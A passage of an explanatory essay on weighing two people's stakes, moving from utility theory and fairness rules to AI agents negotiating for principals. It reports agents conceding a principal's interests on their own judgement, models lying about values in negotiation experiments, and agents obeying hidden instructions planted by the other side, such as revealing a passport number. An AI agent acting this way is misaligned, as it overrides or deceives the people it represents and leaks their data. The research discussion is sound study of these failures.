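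We can do the same for the cousins. Suppose Ana gains 1 from the piano and Ben gains 100, each on their own scale, and one of Ben's units is worth r of Ana's. Ben's gain is then 100r in Ana's units, which is larger than hers whenever r is above 0.01. If the plausible values of r run from 0.1 to 10, Ben's gain is between 10 and 1,000 times Ana's, and we can accept the second premise without knowing r exactly. If they run from 0.001 to 10, Ben's gain could be anywhere from a tenth of Ana's to 1,000 times hers, so we can't tell whose gain is larger.

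The range has to come from evidence such as Ben's lost pupils, not from the figures 1 and 100. If a clerk rewrites Ben's 100 as 1, he must also change the range from 0.1 to 10 into 10 to 1,000. A range that settles one dispute may not settle another. If Ben gained only 5 on his original scale, values of r from 0.1 to 10 would put his gain between 0.5 and 50 in Ana's units, and we couldn't say whose gain was larger.

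It is tempting to deal with a wide range by taking an average, but this can give contradictory answers. Suppose r is equally likely to be 0.001 or 10:

- In Ana's units, her gain is 1 and Ben's is either 0.1 or 1,000. His average is about 500, so he seems to have more at stake.
- In Ben's units, his gain is 100 and Ana's is either 1,000 or 0.1. Her average is about 500, so she seems to have more at stake.

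Both calculations use the same possibilities and differ only in which unit we hold fixed. An arbitrator could avoid the contradiction by measuring both gains against something worth about the same to each cousin, such as a night's sleep. Without something like that, the evidence doesn't show whose gain is larger.

### Values that don't fit on one scale

Sometimes a problem arises before we compare one person's stakes with another's. Suppose Ana can't decide between the piano, which reminds her of her aunt, and a year of sailing. If she were indifferent, adding $100 to the sailing would make her prefer it, but she still can't decide. Because she can't compare the two options, she doesn't meet the first of the von Neumann-Morgenstern conditions, and no single utility function represents her preferences. We could instead use several functions, some of which set her gain from the piano at 1 and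 others as high as 5.

This gap is within Ana's own values and would exist even if she had no cousin. It is separate from the lack of a common unit between her and Ben. A perfect method for comparing people wouldn't help Ana weigh her aunt's memory against sailing, and if she decided how to weigh them, we still wouldn't know how her units compare with Ben's.

Neither gap necessarily prevents a decision. If Ana's gain lies between 1 and 5, Ben's is 100, and r lies between 0.1 and 10, then his gain is at least 10 in her units, which is more than hers. If r could be as low as 0.02, his gain could be as low as 2, and the answer would depend on how Ana resolves her own uncertainty. *Utilitarianism with and without expected utility* (McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas, 2020) develops a utilitarian theory that allows for such gaps. It derives society's ranking from a single ranking that covers comparisons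 within and between people. If that single ranking leaves two things unranked against each other, society's ranking may leave some options unranked too.

People also sometimes refuse to trade a value for anything else. Ben might say that playing his aunt's piano is a duty to her memory, and that no amount of money could make up for losing it. Money is then a bad measure of his stake, but his refusal only ranks the duty above other things that matter to him. It doesn't show that his stake is infinite, or even larger than Ana's. Ana might feel the same way about keeping the piano in the family home. If every refusal to trade counted as an unlimited stake, both cousins would have one, and comparing their stakes wouldn't help us decide.

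### Should the larger gain win?

Suppose we have established that Ben's gain is larger. Harsanyi's best-known reason for giving him the piano is that you would choose this if you cared only about your own prospects and had an equal chance of being Ana or Ben, with that cousin's tastes. If the piano is worth 15 to Ana and 30 to Ben on a common scale, giving it to her is worth 7.5 to you on average and giving it to him is worth 15.

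An equal chance of being either cousin turns a conflict between two people into a gamble for one, in which the person who might lose might also gain. But Ana knows that she is Ana, and she loses the piano without getting any of Ben's enjoyment. Binmore opens his article with Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, admitting that "a gain to one man is no gain to another". The thought experiment may still be a good way of being impartial, but it assumes that impartiality means treating other people's gains like one's own possible gains. Someone who rejects the third premise will dispute that assumption.

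#### Chances in proportion to claims

John Broome suggests that fairness requires satisfying people's claims in proportion to their strength. If the good can't be divided, each person should get a chance of it in proportion to their claim. Segal (2004), in *Fair Bias*, turns this into a formula by measuring claims with utilities on a common scale. If Ben would gain 30 from the piano and Ana would gain 15, Ben gets it with probability 2/3 and Ana with probability 1/3. Segal proves that maximising the sum of the square roots of the two expected utilities gives this proportional split.

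| Rule | Ben's chance | Ben's expected gain | Ana's expected gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger gain wins (utilitarian) | 1 | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Chances in proportion to gains | 2/3 | 20 | 5 | 25 |
| Nash | 1/2 | 15 | 7.5 | 22.5 |
| Equal-gain | 1/3 | 10 | 10 | 20 |

Proportional chances give Ben's larger gain some weight while still giving Ana a chance. They also change gradually with new evidence. If the two gains were 30 and 29.9, the utilitarian solution would give Ben the piano for certain, and a small correction to Ana's number could reverse the decision. Under the proportional rule, his chance would be just over 50 per cent.

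A weighted lottery sometimes gives the good to the person who would benefit less. In one of Segal's examples, two dying patients need a single dose of medicine. It would save the first with a probability of 1/2 and the second with a probability of 1/4, so the first patient gets the dose with a probability of 2/3. If the same choice arose in 120 hospitals, this rule would save 50 people on average. Always treating the first patient would save 60, and a fair coin would save 45. It is hard to justify the ten additional deaths to the families by saying that the lottery was fairer. The lottery is easier to defend for a piano, where the loss is some enjoyment or income.

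Segal also uses rescues to argue against the Nash solution as a rule for fair chances. A boat can make one trip to a volcanic island, where 100 people are waiting in the north and 50 in the south. If the boat has 50 seats, it can save 50 people at either end. If it has 100 seats, it can save 100 people in the north but still only 50 in the south, so each additional seat between 50 and 100 seems to strengthen the case for going north. Maximising the sum of the square roots of everyone's expected utilities raises the probability of going north from 2/3 with 50 seats to 4/5 with 100. The Nash solution, which maximises the product of those utilities, keeps it at 2/3.

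Broome doesn't mean "proportion" to be exact, and Segal notes that Broome disagrees with some of these conclusions. When a rescuer can save either five people or one, Broome would save the five without a lottery. Broome also holds that a claim is owed to a particular person, and that not every benefit creates one. If the aunt promised Ana the piano, Ana has a claim that doesn't depend on how much she would enjoy it. Ben's larger gain is then a reason to favour him, but we can't assume that it gives him a stronger claim.

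#### Power in proportion to stakes

Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that people should have power over a decision in proportion to their stakes in it. They consider equal votes appropriate when stakes are roughly equal, as in a general election. When stakes are very unequal, they find equal votes disrespectful, because people who hardly care can overrule someone whose life depends on the result. They see the same principle in letting towns settle local matters and letting individuals decide what to think or where to live.

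*The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes* (Angell and Huseby 2020) gives an example with three people and three proposals. Each proposal would greatly benefit one person and slightly bother the other two. With equal votes, all three proposals lose two to one. If votes are weighted by how much each person is affected, all three pass, and everyone is better off because each person's large benefit outweighs the two small annoyances. But as with the trade of the piano for the dinghy, the three people could have agreed to this without comparing their gains. The comparison is necessary only if there is a single proposal.

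With only two people, dividing votes gives a different result from dividing chances. If Ben has two votes and Ana has one, Ben wins every time, whereas a lottery with two-to-one odds in his favor would give Ana the piano a third of the time. Brighouse and Fleurbaey acknowledge that a vote between two people allows only three distributions of power: one person decides, the other decides, or both must agree. So the principle sounds like a compromise, but when applied to votes it would give Ben the piano outright, as the utilitarian solution does.

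They also prove that if each voter's weight is the difference the decision would make to that person's interests, and everyone votes for the option that is better for them, the winning option has the larger total benefit, because the winning side has the larger total weight. Officials need to know how much the decision affects each person but not which option each prefers, since the vote reveals that. Blackorby (1975), in *Degrees of Cardinality and Aggregate Partial Orderings*, had earlier proposed a procedure that gives people more say over a pair of options the more strongly they feel about it relative to some norm.

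Brighouse and Fleurbaey's theorem allows us to give extra weight to people who are badly off. Suppose we take the square root of each person's level of well-being before calculating gains. If the piano would raise Ana from 4 to 9 and Ben from 64 to 81, the square roots rise from 2 to 3 and from 8 to 9. Ana's gain of 5 then counts as much as Ben's gain of 17. Anyone who finds this plausible must reject the third premise as it stands, because on this view the size of the gains is not all that matters. They must also compare levels of well-being, which the original argument was meant to avoid.

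Angell and Huseby object that, under this approach, two equally well-off people would have equal stakes even if a decision affected one hugely and the other barely. That seems to be a misreading, since the theorem's weights depend on how much the decision changes each person's situation. Their stronger objection is that people disagree about what justice requires, and weights based on one theory of justice would partly settle that disagreement before anybody voted.

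Some writers prefer to weight votes by how much a decision affects a person's interests, because they think people should be able to shape their own lives. They admit that this would sometimes give more influence to rich people, who own more things that decisions can affect. But they reply that a large sum of money need not be an important interest, and that a poor community about to lose a place central to its way of life may have more at stake than a billionaire with a risky investment.

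Robert Goodin and Ana Tanasoca proposed a different scheme, in which everyone has the same total voting power and can spread it over the decisions that affect them. It resembles dividing each cousin's stakes by that cousin's average, so it needs no comparison of gains. Angell and Huseby reject it because someone affected by many important decisions would have less say over each.

#### The utility monster

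Robert Nozick imagined a *utility monster*, a being that gains far more from every sacrifice than other people lose by making it. Utilitarianism then seems to require, in his words, that "we all be sacrificed in the monster's maw". The example tests whether we would accept this conclusion even if we could compare gains and knew that the monster's were larger. If Ben enjoyed everything a thousand times as much as Ana, a rule that favors the larger stakes would give him the piano, the dinghy, her house and her food.

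Barta (2021), in *A Bestiary of Utility Monsters*, reviews several replies:

- We could accept the conclusion and feed the monster, which Barta thinks should be a last resort.
- We could follow Nozick and deny that anyone may be forced to make such sacrifices. Barta objects that this would also excuse a person who lets a child drown in a shallow pond to avoid getting wet.
- We could say, as Hausman does, that differences in utility are arbitrary, so the monster is impossible. Barta answers that some things do seem comparable, and that we often have to act as if people's gains were comparable anyway.
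- Derek Parfit replied that the monster's life would have to be millions of times better than that of anyone we know, which we can't really imagine. Barta thinks that a moral theory should cover possible beings as well as actual ones, and that artificial minds might one day fit the description.

Barta traces the trouble with the utility monster to the fact that its gains never diminish. Unequal treatment as such isn't the problem, since nobody minds when a doctor sees a dying patient before someone with a sprained ankle. Ordinary people's gains do diminish, so a second piano would probably do less for Ben than a first one would for Ana. If so, the utilitarian solution would give the second piano to Ana.

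Some other ways of sharing handle the monster no better. If it would gain a million times as much from the piano as Ana would, giving each a chance proportional to their gain leaves her with about one chance in a million. The equal-gain solution protects her by giving the monster almost no chance, but it would also give almost no chance to a patient who needs an operation a million times more than Ana needs a piano.

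A more limited version of the third premise might avoid the problems raised by both the monster and the drowning child. It would require people to give way when the other person's gain is much larger and their own loss is small, up to a limit on the total they give up over time. Without that limit, a monster that asked for a dollar every hour would eventually take everything Ana had. If Ana let Ben have the piano, she would lose an ornament in the hall, which is well within any reasonable limit. If he came back the next year for the dinghy, she could fairly ask him to count what she had already given up.

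## Can an AI agent give way on its principal's behalf?

If Ana lets Ben have the piano, she gives up something of her own. Suppose instead that each cousin has an AI agent, a program that negotiates for them and can commit them to a deal. The person an agent negotiates for is its *principal*. Ana's agent finds out that Ben will lose half his pupils without the piano, while Ana would only have an empty space in her hall. If the agent lets Ben have the piano, Ana bears the loss and may never learn why her agent gave it up.

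People have already let AI agents make smaller decisions of this kind. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 of the AI company's employees let copies of its model Claude buy and sell their belongings for a week without anyone approving individual deals. The agents made 186 deals, worth just over $4,000 in total, and the participants then met to swap the goods.

### Who decides that Ana should give way?

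Ana may want her agent to give way. She may have told it to let Ben have the piano if he needs it for work, or she may simply care how he gets on. One participant in Project Deal wanted to be thought of as "nice and not a haggler". An agent that follows such a wish isn't sacrificing its principal's interests, because being kind to the other side is one of them. The agent has to understand what Ana wants, but she decides how her gain compares with Ben's.

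Ana's fondness for Ben isn't an instruction to give way to him, though. Suppose her utility is 1 if she gets the piano, 0 if the charity sells it, and 0.4 if Ben gets it. A lottery that gives her the piano with probability p is then worth 0.4 + 0.6p to her and 1 − p to Ben, and the Nash solution sets p at 1/6. If her utility when Ben gets the piano were 0.5, the Nash solution would give it to him outright, although she would still much rather have it herself. An agent that hid her fondness would get her a fair coin toss, which she would prefer in both cases. So the agent needs to know how much Ana is willing to give up for Ben, not just that she likes him.

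Both cousins might instead have accepted a rule in advance, such as letting whoever has an unusually high stake win. In the earlier series of disputes, that rule left both of them 41 per cent better off than coin tosses did. Ana's agent would then give way because she promised to follow the rule. The agent has to know that both cousins accepted the rule and that it covers this dispute, but it doesn't have to believe that Ben gains more than Ana on a common scale.

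Agents might make such agreements easier to keep, since Ana will be tempted to back out on the day she is due to lose. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes experiments in which delegation seemed to work as a commitment because participants couldn't change course during the game. *未来买东西不用自己砍价？* (2026), 凤凰网科技's Chinese summary of a Financial Times report, describes a related idea that Anthropic has reportedly explored, in which users sign a document confirming the agent's task and the rules it must follow.

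#### Acting on its own judgement

The hard case is when Ana's agent gives way without being told to, because it judges that Ben would gain more. The agent has to compare how much each cousin would gain, using evidence such as Ben's income or how each would use the piano. It also needs the authority to sacrifice Ana's interests for Ben's benefit.

To give way to a party with more at stake, an agent needs both its principal's permission and a way to compare the two parties' gains. Ana's bank couldn't send her savings to a stranger even if it could prove that he needed them more than she did. If Ana gave her agent complete discretion, it still couldn't tell from two separate utility functions whose gain was larger.

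The law has long governed the authority of human agents. Liu (2026), in *Faithful Delegates?*, starts from the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of American law under which an agent must act loyally for the principal's benefit, stay within its actual authority and keep the principal's confidences. Liu turns these duties into tests for AI negotiators. The tests count an agent as disloyal if it accepts terms worse than the principal's stated limit. If Ana would accept any chance of the piano above 30 per cent, an agent that settled for 31 per cent when it could have had 50 would pass. Liu separately measures how far above the limit an agent gets, which would reveal any generosity the principal hadn't asked for.

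The case for letting agents give way is strongest when the difference in stakes is huge, the principal would lose little and there is no time to ask. Suppose Ana's and Ben's agents are competing for the last seat on a flight that will sell out in seconds. Ben is trying to reach his dying father, and Ana would get home two hours earlier. Ana would probably be ashamed to learn that her agent had held out. A second argument is that one model may negotiate for millions of people, so its readiness to yield works like a general rule. A typical user will sometimes be in Ana's position and sometimes in Ben's, and may well do better under such a rule than if every agent fought for every seat.

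But Ana never accepted the rule, and she may not be a typical user. Someone whose stakes are rarely large would keep giving way and seldom get anything back. If agents were known to yield to need, people would also invent needs.

Agents often know very little about their principals, too. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), employees in six offices each had a five-minute chat with Claude about their reading and sent an agent to trade a book for them. The employees and their agents also ranked ten books. For any two books, the agent agreed with its principal about which was better 61 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Anthropic called this surprisingly good for such a short conversation, and it probably is. But if an agent misjudges its own principal's preferences that often, it can't reliably judge whether a stranger would enjoy a book more than its principal would.

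It can also be hard to tell concern for the other side from weakness. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) suggest that training language models to please people may make them concede too early or accept the other side's view of the dispute. An agent that gives Ben the piano might have weighed his pupils against Ana's hall, or it might just be agreeable, and it could give the same explanation in either case.

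The airport example is appealing largely because we're confident that Ana would have said yes. If her agent can reach her, it should ask, which takes only one turn of the negotiation in Liu's tests. If it can't reach her, acting on a wish she very probably has is different from overruling her, and it can tell her afterwards what it did. But if the agent expects her to refuse, the size of Ben's gain may give Ana a good reason to give way without giving her agent permission to do it for her.

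Agents have already done something like this on a small scale. According to 凤凰网科技, some of the more cooperative agents in Project Swap knowingly accepted books that their principals had ranked lower, so that every agent could bring a book home. The organisers wanted everyone to go home with a book they would enjoy. If the participants shared that aim, their agents were following a rule the participants had accepted. But if a participant wanted only the best book available, the agent gave up some of what that participant wanted on its own judgement.

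### One agent for both cousins

Ana and Ben could avoid the conflict of loyalties by hiring a single AI mediator. A mediator owes both of them a fair hearing, so it doesn't betray Ana by taking Ben's pupils into account.

The parties could also tell a mediator things that it would be foolish to tell an opponent. In Liu's tests, the other side is a fixed program that offers exactly the principal's limit once the agent reveals it. On average, a simple rule-based agent got 70 per cent of the gain that a faithful agent could have got, but it got nothing when it added a sentence stating the limit. The program also concedes less if the agent reveals that the principal has a deadline or no alternative. Ben's agent would therefore have good reason to hide how much he depends on the piano, even though a rule that favours larger stakes would need that information.

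The mediator still has to compare the cousins' gains and choose a rule, and both cousins have to accept its choice. If they only ask for "a fair outcome", Ana may expect a coin toss while Ben expects the mediator to consider his pupils. If the mediator then gave Ben the piano, it would be using authority Ana didn't know she had granted.

Two agents from the same developer still work for one cousin each, though together they may look like a mediator. They probably compare people's gains in similar ways, so they might quickly agree that Ben has more at stake. Their agreement is weak evidence that he does, because two copies of a model are likely to make the same mistakes. If they settle the matter by asking what would be best overall, they are in effect mediating, which Ana didn't hire her agent to do.

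An exchange in Project Deal gives a harmless example of how this might start. One principal had let their agent buy itself a gift. The agent offered $3 for 19 ping-pong balls, and the seller's agent expressed delight that they were "finding their way to a fellow Claude". If a salary or a house were at stake, a principal would want to know whether their agent regarded the other side's agent as an opponent or a colleague.

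### What happens if the larger claim wins

Suppose the cousins agree that whoever would gain more gets the piano, and each agent states its principal's gain. Ana's agent says 1 and Ben's says 10. Ana's agent could have said 11, and Ben's could then have said 12. There is no penalty for a higher claim, and it can only help, so neither agent has a reason to stop, and an honest agent loses to a dishonest one. The claims end up unrelated to the facts, so they don't show who would gain more.

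Giving each party a chance in proportion to its claim has the same problem. If Ana's agent claims a and Ben's agent claims b, Ben's chance is b/(a + b), which always rises as b increases.

In *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026) tested almost exactly this rule. Two copies of a language model, each with a private value, talked for three rounds and then each stated a value. They divided 100 tokens in proportion to the stated values. Honest agents with values of 1 and 99, for example, would get 1 and 99 tokens. The experiment covered six models and 5,400 negotiations, with instructions that ranged from forbidding manipulation to permitting it. Any overstatement of more than 10 per cent counted as a lie.

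When Claude Opus 4.7 and Llama 3.3 lied, they usually did so modestly, for instance by stating 11 instead of 10. Among the other four models, between 76 and 100 per cent of lies exceeded the true value by more than 200, and some reached a trillion, the highest value the experiment allowed. If both agents claim this maximum, each gets 50 tokens, whatever the true values are. The rule was supposed to respond to stakes, but in this case it gives the same even split that a scale-invariant solution would have given for the piano.

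A large enough penalty almost stopped the lying in five of the six models. At its highest level, the penalty exceeded anything a model could gain by lying. Llama, the only model that didn't reason before answering, hardly responded to the penalty. All six models lied in less than 5 per cent of negotiations when they were told not to lie.

This is encouraging, but Zaman and colleagues could punish every lie because they had assigned the true values themselves. Nobody has a record of what the piano is worth to Ben. An arbitrator could still base the comparison on facts that leave a record, such as how many pupils he has, and penalise false statements about them.

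#### Misreporting to a solution that ignores scale

Under the Nash solution, Ben's agent gains nothing by multiplying all his utilities by a million. It can still lie about the shape of his utility function, or about how much he values one thing relative to another.

In the pie example, Ben gets a third of the pie if he truthfully reports that his utility is the square root of his share, and half if he claims that it rises in proportion to his share. Vincent Crawford and Hal Varian showed in *Distortion of Preferences and the Nash Theory of Bargaining* (1979) that claiming proportional utility is best for each party in such a division, whatever their true utility is and whatever the other party reports. If both do so, they split the pie evenly. The Nash solution then no longer gives a smaller share to the party who is more afraid of risk, which many people would count as an improvement, but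 the split also doesn't depend on either party's true utility.

Lies can do more damage when there are several goods. The dinghy was worth 10 to Ana and the piano 1, while Ben's values were the reverse, so the Nash solution gave each cousin their favourite. Suppose Ben's agent is honest, but Ana's agent claims that she values the piano almost ten times as much as the dinghy. The dinghy now appears to be worth little to her, so the Nash solution gives her the dinghy plus about a 45 per cent chance of getting the piano. Her true utility rises from 10 to about 10.45, and Ben's falls from 10 to about 5.5.

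In *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem* (1981), Joel Sobel studied what happens when both sides misreport in this way. He found that the result can be the division a market would produce if both people had equal budgets. For the cousins, this means each agent claims to value the two items equally, and neither can then do better by changing its claim. The trade of the piano for the dinghy is one of the divisions the Nash solution then ranks as best, but many others tie with it, including one in which Ana gets the piano and Ben the dinghy. Picking the trade from among them requires knowing what the agents have concealed.

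Scales built from each party's own range or variance are open to other tricks. Suppose the cousins have to choose one of four holidays together, and these are their true utilities:

| Holiday | Ana | Ben | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sailing | 1 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| Walking | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| Music course | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Camping | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both cousins' utilities already run from 0 to 1, so range normalisation picks the walking holiday when both agents report honestly. If Ana's agent reports 0.2 for walking instead of 0.7, sailing wins. If Ben's agent then reports 0 for everything except the music course, sailing and music tie at 1. A coin toss to break the tie is worth 0.5 to Ana and 0.55 to Ben, and both would have preferred the walking holiday.

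Under variance normalisation, a party can gain by pretending to be picky. In the earlier choice between ten holidays, Ana's wish for the only sailing trip outweighed Ben's liking for five music courses. If Ben's agent claims he wants just one of those courses, his preference for it counts as much as hers for sailing, and the two options tie.

Agents can also manipulate the list of options. Adding a terrible option can change the result, as the rat experiments did for Abdullah, so an agent may have a reason to propose options that it never expects anyone to accept.

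Peitler has designed a procedure that punishes exaggeration and leads to the relative utilitarian solution. Each party proposes an agreement and states how good it is for each party, as a fraction of the best that party could get. If the proposals differ, the one whose fractions add up to the most goes forward. Each party may then accept it or gamble on getting their best possible result, with a chance equal to their stated fraction. A party rated at 0.6, for example, could take a 60 per cent chance. If anyone takes the gamble, everyone else gets no more than they would have had without a deal.

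In the pie example, the relative utilitarian solution gives Ana three quarters of the pie, for a total of 1.25. Ben would prefer an even split, which is worth 0.5 to her and about 0.71 to him. To raise that split's total above 1.25, his agent could claim that half the pie is worth 0.6 to her. But Ana prefers a 60 per cent chance of the whole pie to half of it for certain, so she rejects the split and Ben gets nothing. The procedure works because the parties know each other's preferences even if the arbitrator doesn't, but two agents that have just met are unlikely to have that knowledge.

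#### Making a large claim expensive

Money is the most familiar way to discourage exaggeration. Suppose each agent writes down a bid for the piano, and the higher bidder gets it but pays only the lower bid, which goes to charity. If the piano is worth $500 to Ana and Ben bids $300, she pays $300 whether she bids $500 or $5,000. Bidding above $500 changes the result only if Ben also bids more than $500, and then she pays more than the piano is worth to her. So each agent does best to bid honestly.

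Albayaydh and Zhao ran a similar auction 30 times with each of two language models. The best strategy for both models was to bid honestly. One bid its exact value every time, while the other came close but was exactly truthful in only 3.3 per cent of trials. The item still always went to the agent that valued it most.

Even honest bids measure only willingness to pay, so the auction favours the richer cousin. Giving the winner's payment to the loser would partly offset this, but the loser's agent could then exaggerate again, raising its bid to increase the compensation.

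Agents can be given a fixed budget of claims that a dispute is important, which requires no payments. Matthew Jackson and Hugo Sonnenschein developed the general theory in *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions* (2007). In the earlier series of disputes, each dispute is worth 1 or 10 to each cousin with equal chances. If each agent may call only half of the disputes important, then with two disputes it has to call one important and the other minor.

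1. Half the time the agents choose different disputes, and each wins the one it called important. That dispute is worth 7.75 on average, because at least one of the two is worth 10 three times out of four.
2. Half the time they choose the same dispute. They toss a coin for each one, which is worth 5.5 in total.
3. The average is about 6.6 for the pair, or 3.3 per dispute.

Coin tosses alone gave each cousin 2.75, and perfect honesty gave 3.875. Linking two disputes therefore achieves half of the possible improvement. Jackson and Sonnenschein proved that the loss from misreporting shrinks towards zero as more decisions are linked. An agent that called a trivial dispute important would waste a claim it could have used on something its principal cares about.

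Whoever sets the budget has to know how often each cousin's stakes are high. An agent can also pad the list with disputes its principal doesn't care about, call them all minor and save its claims for the rest. And Ben gets the same number of claims as Ana even if each of his disputes is worth a thousand times as much as hers.

| Device | What limits a large claim | Which stakes it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
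| Larger claim wins | Nothing | None |
| Penalty for lying | Someone can check the truth | Between parties, if the facts can be put on a common scale |
| Nash solution, range or variance | Multiplying every utility has no effect | Within a party, if the agents are honest about the rest |
| Peitler's procedure | The other party can take the stated fraction | Within a party, as a share of its best result |
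| Auction | The winner pays | Between parties, if money matters equally to both |
| Fixed budget | Each claim uses up part of the budget | Within a party, compared with its other disputes |

Most of these devices could get an agent to report honestly whether the piano matters more to Ben than his other disputes do. But they can't show that it matters more to him than to Ana without facts about the cousins' lives or an assumption about money.

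### What AI negotiators have done so far

In trials with real principals, the quality of the agent has mattered more than what the principal asked for. In two of the four markets that Anthropic ran for Project Deal, participants had an even chance of being represented by Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's best model, or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Opus sold the same item for about $2.68 more than Haiku and bought it for about $2.45 less, when the median price was $12. Opus sold one broken bicycle for $65, while Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38.

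Participants rated deals made by Opus and Haiku almost equally fair, with averages of 4.05 and 4.06 on a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on prices once Anthropic accounted for the higher asking prices of the people who gave such instructions. Anthropic also found in Project Swap that the model made more difference than the instructions, though according to 凤凰网科技 the agents told to be ruthless did slightly better.

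This is awkward for any principal who wants to decide in advance when to give way. If telling an agent to "bargain hard" hardly changes the price, telling it to "be generous to people who need it more" may not do much either. And if people can't tell that they had the weaker agent, they probably wouldn't notice if their agent gave away too much.

Delegating can also benefit the other side. In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people traded coloured chips in groups of three. Each chip colour was worth different amounts to different players. In one game, players could let an AI delegate take a turn for them. In the others, an AI adviser suggested moves, or a coach commented on the player's own plans. Groups with delegates achieved about 8 percentage points more of the possible gains from trade than earlier groups without AI, but the difference was not statistically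 significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

In the games with delegates, players who never used theirs to make an offer did slightly better than those who did. They averaged 21.8 per cent of the group's maximum possible gain, compared with 20.1 per cent for players who used their delegate to make offers and 17.9 per cent for players in groups without AI. Better offers from the delegates may have helped everyone, but Zhu and colleagues caution that skilled players may also have preferred to play for themselves. If they played again, 19 per cent of participants would want a delegate, while 44 per cent would prefer the adviser, often because it left them in control.

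An earlier experiment with the same game shows that agents can match people's results while bargaining differently. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 216 people with models from 2024. In the medium-difficulty game, the best model achieved 62 per cent of the possible gains and the people 59 per cent. But GPT-4o made cautious offers that left the other players a good deal, while people more often proposed trades that looked even but were rejected. The models seem to have conceded more, although nobody had asked them to.

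Agents with different needs sometimes split resources equally without finding out what those needs are. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026) tested agents that drew on shared resources for different projects. Both agents asked for identical amounts in 12.5 per cent of rounds, and about half of those rounds ended with a worse result than the agents could have reached. By asking each other what they were working on, the agents could have found an unequal division that was better for them jointly. Their problem was easier than deciding whose need is greater, a hard question to which an equal split may be a reasonable answer.

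Measures of success often don't allow for justified generosity. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) judges agents in supply-chain negotiations by whether they advance their principals' economic interests. That test is sensible for a purchasing department, but it would record the same loss whether Ana's agent let Ben have the piano at her request or because Ben's agent had tricked it.

An AI agent can be tricked into giving way. Liu tested 17 models with freely available weights, though not the strongest commercial ones, in disputes over matters such as refunds and deposits. Of the 13,755 agreements they reached, 48 per cent breached at least one of the duties of loyalty, authority and confidentiality. When the other side hid an instruction in its message, for instance to reveal a passport number, the models followed it in 5 to 57 per cent of cases. An agent that can be manipulated this way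 isn't ready to decide which pleas of hardship deserve a concession.

#### Building the Nash solution into an agent

In *Differentiable Normative Guidance for Nash Bargaining Solution Recovery*, Singh, Borkotokey and Kumar (2026) argue that agents should aim at a bargaining solution rather than imitate people, because models trained on human negotiations copy human faults, such as settling too early. Their system starts from random numbers and refines them step by step into a pair of utilities. In the last steps, a correction pushes the pair towards a larger Nash product and away from any result that leaves a party worse off than it would be without a deal.

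No party did worse than its fallback in the tests. On artificial problems with a known answer, the system reached 99.45 per cent of the score for a perfect match with the Nash solution. It reached 88.67 per cent on one set of human negotiations and 54.24 per cent on another, 20 to 60 percentage points higher than comparable systems without the correction.

Singh and colleagues call the results equitable, which assumes that the Nash solution is the right target. A perfect version of their system would toss a coin for the piano however much Ben needed it, and would pay the starving worker $33. People depart from the Nash solution partly by mistake and partly because they consider what each side stands to earn, as the experiments with poker chips and lottery tickets found. Steering an agent towards the Nash solution removes that consideration along with the mistakes.

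*Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) uses the Nash solution more cautiously, as a descriptive baseline to show which side did better. In its experiments, a buyer and a seller bargain over a price, and the solution divides the gain from trade equally between them. Using this baseline doesn't imply that the agents should have split the gain equally.

### When the agents disagree about what is fair

Two honest agents can agree on every fact and still fail to make a deal. Suppose both accept that the piano would benefit Ben a hundred times as much as Ana. Ben's agent believes in the utilitarian solution and asks for the piano outright. Ana's agent believes in the equal-gain solution and asks for a lottery that gives her a 99 per cent chance of getting it. Each agent thinks the other is unreasonable, and if neither gives way, the executor sells the piano.

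Julian Stastny, Maxime Riché and colleagues studied this problem in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021), using agents that learned simple games by trial and error. The games had several good outcomes, and different ideas of fairness favoured different ones. Agents cooperated with partners that had learned the same idea of fairness, such as maximising the total payoff or making payoffs as equal as possible, but often failed to cooperate with partners that had learned a different one. Agents that could adapt to a partner's idea of fairness cooperated much more often.

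An agent that adapts to the other side's principles can be exploited. If Ana's agent accepts any rule that the other side appears to hold sincerely, Ben's agent can profess the utilitarian solution when Ben has more to gain and the equal-gain solution when he has less. This is the same problem as exaggeration, except that Ben's agent misrepresents its own principles instead of Ben's utilities. An agent that refuses to adapt avoids this but will sometimes fail to reach a deal. Stastny and colleagues concluded that no policy fully escapes this trade-off.

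Anthony DiGiovanni, Jesse Clifton and Nicolas Macé proposed a partial remedy in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024). They consider agents that can read each other's code and renegotiate if their first demands clash. Under fairly mild assumptions about what the agents believe, each can secure at least the worst result that its side would get from any efficient agreement. This guarantee doesn't help when Ana and Ben are in dispute over one piano. Giving it to either of them is efficient, so the worst efficient result for each is no piano. The guarantee is more useful when every efficient agreement leaves both sides with something.

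More recent agents can explain their demands in words, but they still often fail to agree. In *Sharing the Road* (2026), language models bargained over road space on behalf of automated and human-driven traffic. They reached agreement in 35 per cent of trials when one kind of traffic was denser, and in 6.67 per cent when both were equally dense. A visible difference in need may have given one side a reason to yield. Agents with fairness-oriented objectives also seemed more accommodating, though the experiment didn't compare different fairness rules.

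Ana and Ben could reduce the risk of deadlock by choosing a rule before either knows whom it will favour, because neither could then pick the one that suits them. Their agents could propose a rule and work out what each cousin would give up under it. But if the agents adopt the rule without asking, Ana may be bound by a view of fairness she has never heard of and wouldn't accept.
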